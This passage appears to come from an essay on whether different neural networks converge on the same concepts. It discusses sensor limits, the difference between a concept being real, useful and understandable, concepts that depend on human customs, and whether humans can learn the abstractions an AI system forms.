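| Different worlds | Only shared reporting predicts agreement | Any agreement comes from the networks' design |

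Most existing comparisons between networks belong in the top left cell. Comparisons in the bottom right cell are just as important, because without them we can't tell how much agreement to expect from similar architectures alone.

Networks with different sensors may learn different concepts only because their given variables differ. A camera can't detect hardness and sonar can't detect colour, so if a sonar network has no concept of colour, that isn't evidence against the reality of colour. A fair test would cover only properties that both sensors can detect, such as shape. Aristotle listed shape, along with size, number and movement, among the things we perceive with more than one sense, and Locke counted similar properties among those that bodies have whether or not we perceive them.

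### Real, useful and understandable

Discussions of convergence often conflate three properties of a concept: that it corresponds to something real, that it would be useful to any good predictor, and that humans could understand it. A concept can have some of these properties without the others, as the table illustrates.

| Concept | Is it real? | Who needs it for prediction? | Can people understand it? |
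|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature of a gas | Yes, on most views | Anyone who can't track every molecule | Yes |
| "Dragon" in a library of novels | The pattern in the text is, dragons aren't | Anyone who predicts the novels | Yes |
| A loose gear in a sealed clock that drives nothing | Yes | Nobody who only reads the dial | Yes |
| The best summary of a storm, in 10,000 numbers | Perhaps | Anyone who forecasts the storm closely | Not as a whole |

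It is harder to say whether concepts that depend on human customs are "out there". A commenter on Soto's conversation doubts that anyone outside Judaism would naturally form the concept "kosher animal". An alien zoologist probably wouldn't, but an alien who wanted to predict what people buy and eat would need it. That alien would find the rule for land animals quite simple, since they must chew the cud and have split hooves. The theorems could establish only that the concept is useful to any predictor of certain given variables.

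A concept can also match something real and still be hard to read. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* distinguishes disentanglement, in which each part of a representation follows a single factor behind the data, from alignment with human concepts. In the simplest case, alignment also requires that the part rise or fall steadily, on average, as the factor increases. Suppose a network stores temperatures of 10, 11 and 12 degrees as 7, 2 and 9, and scrambles all other temperatures similarly. By the standards of natural latents and condensation, this is exactly the concept of temperature, but a person looking at the numbers might never recognise it.

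Wentworth says in the conversation with Soto that humans can pick up basically any natural abstraction when they need to, even if an AI system came to care about some strange pattern of molecules. A commenter objects that a new concept may depend on layers of other concepts that we would have to learn first, and that the gas example is misleading because a gas has only one useful level of description. The history of science gives both of them some support. Students now learn quantum mechanics in a few years, but physicists took decades to develop the concepts, and the students have teachers who already understand them.
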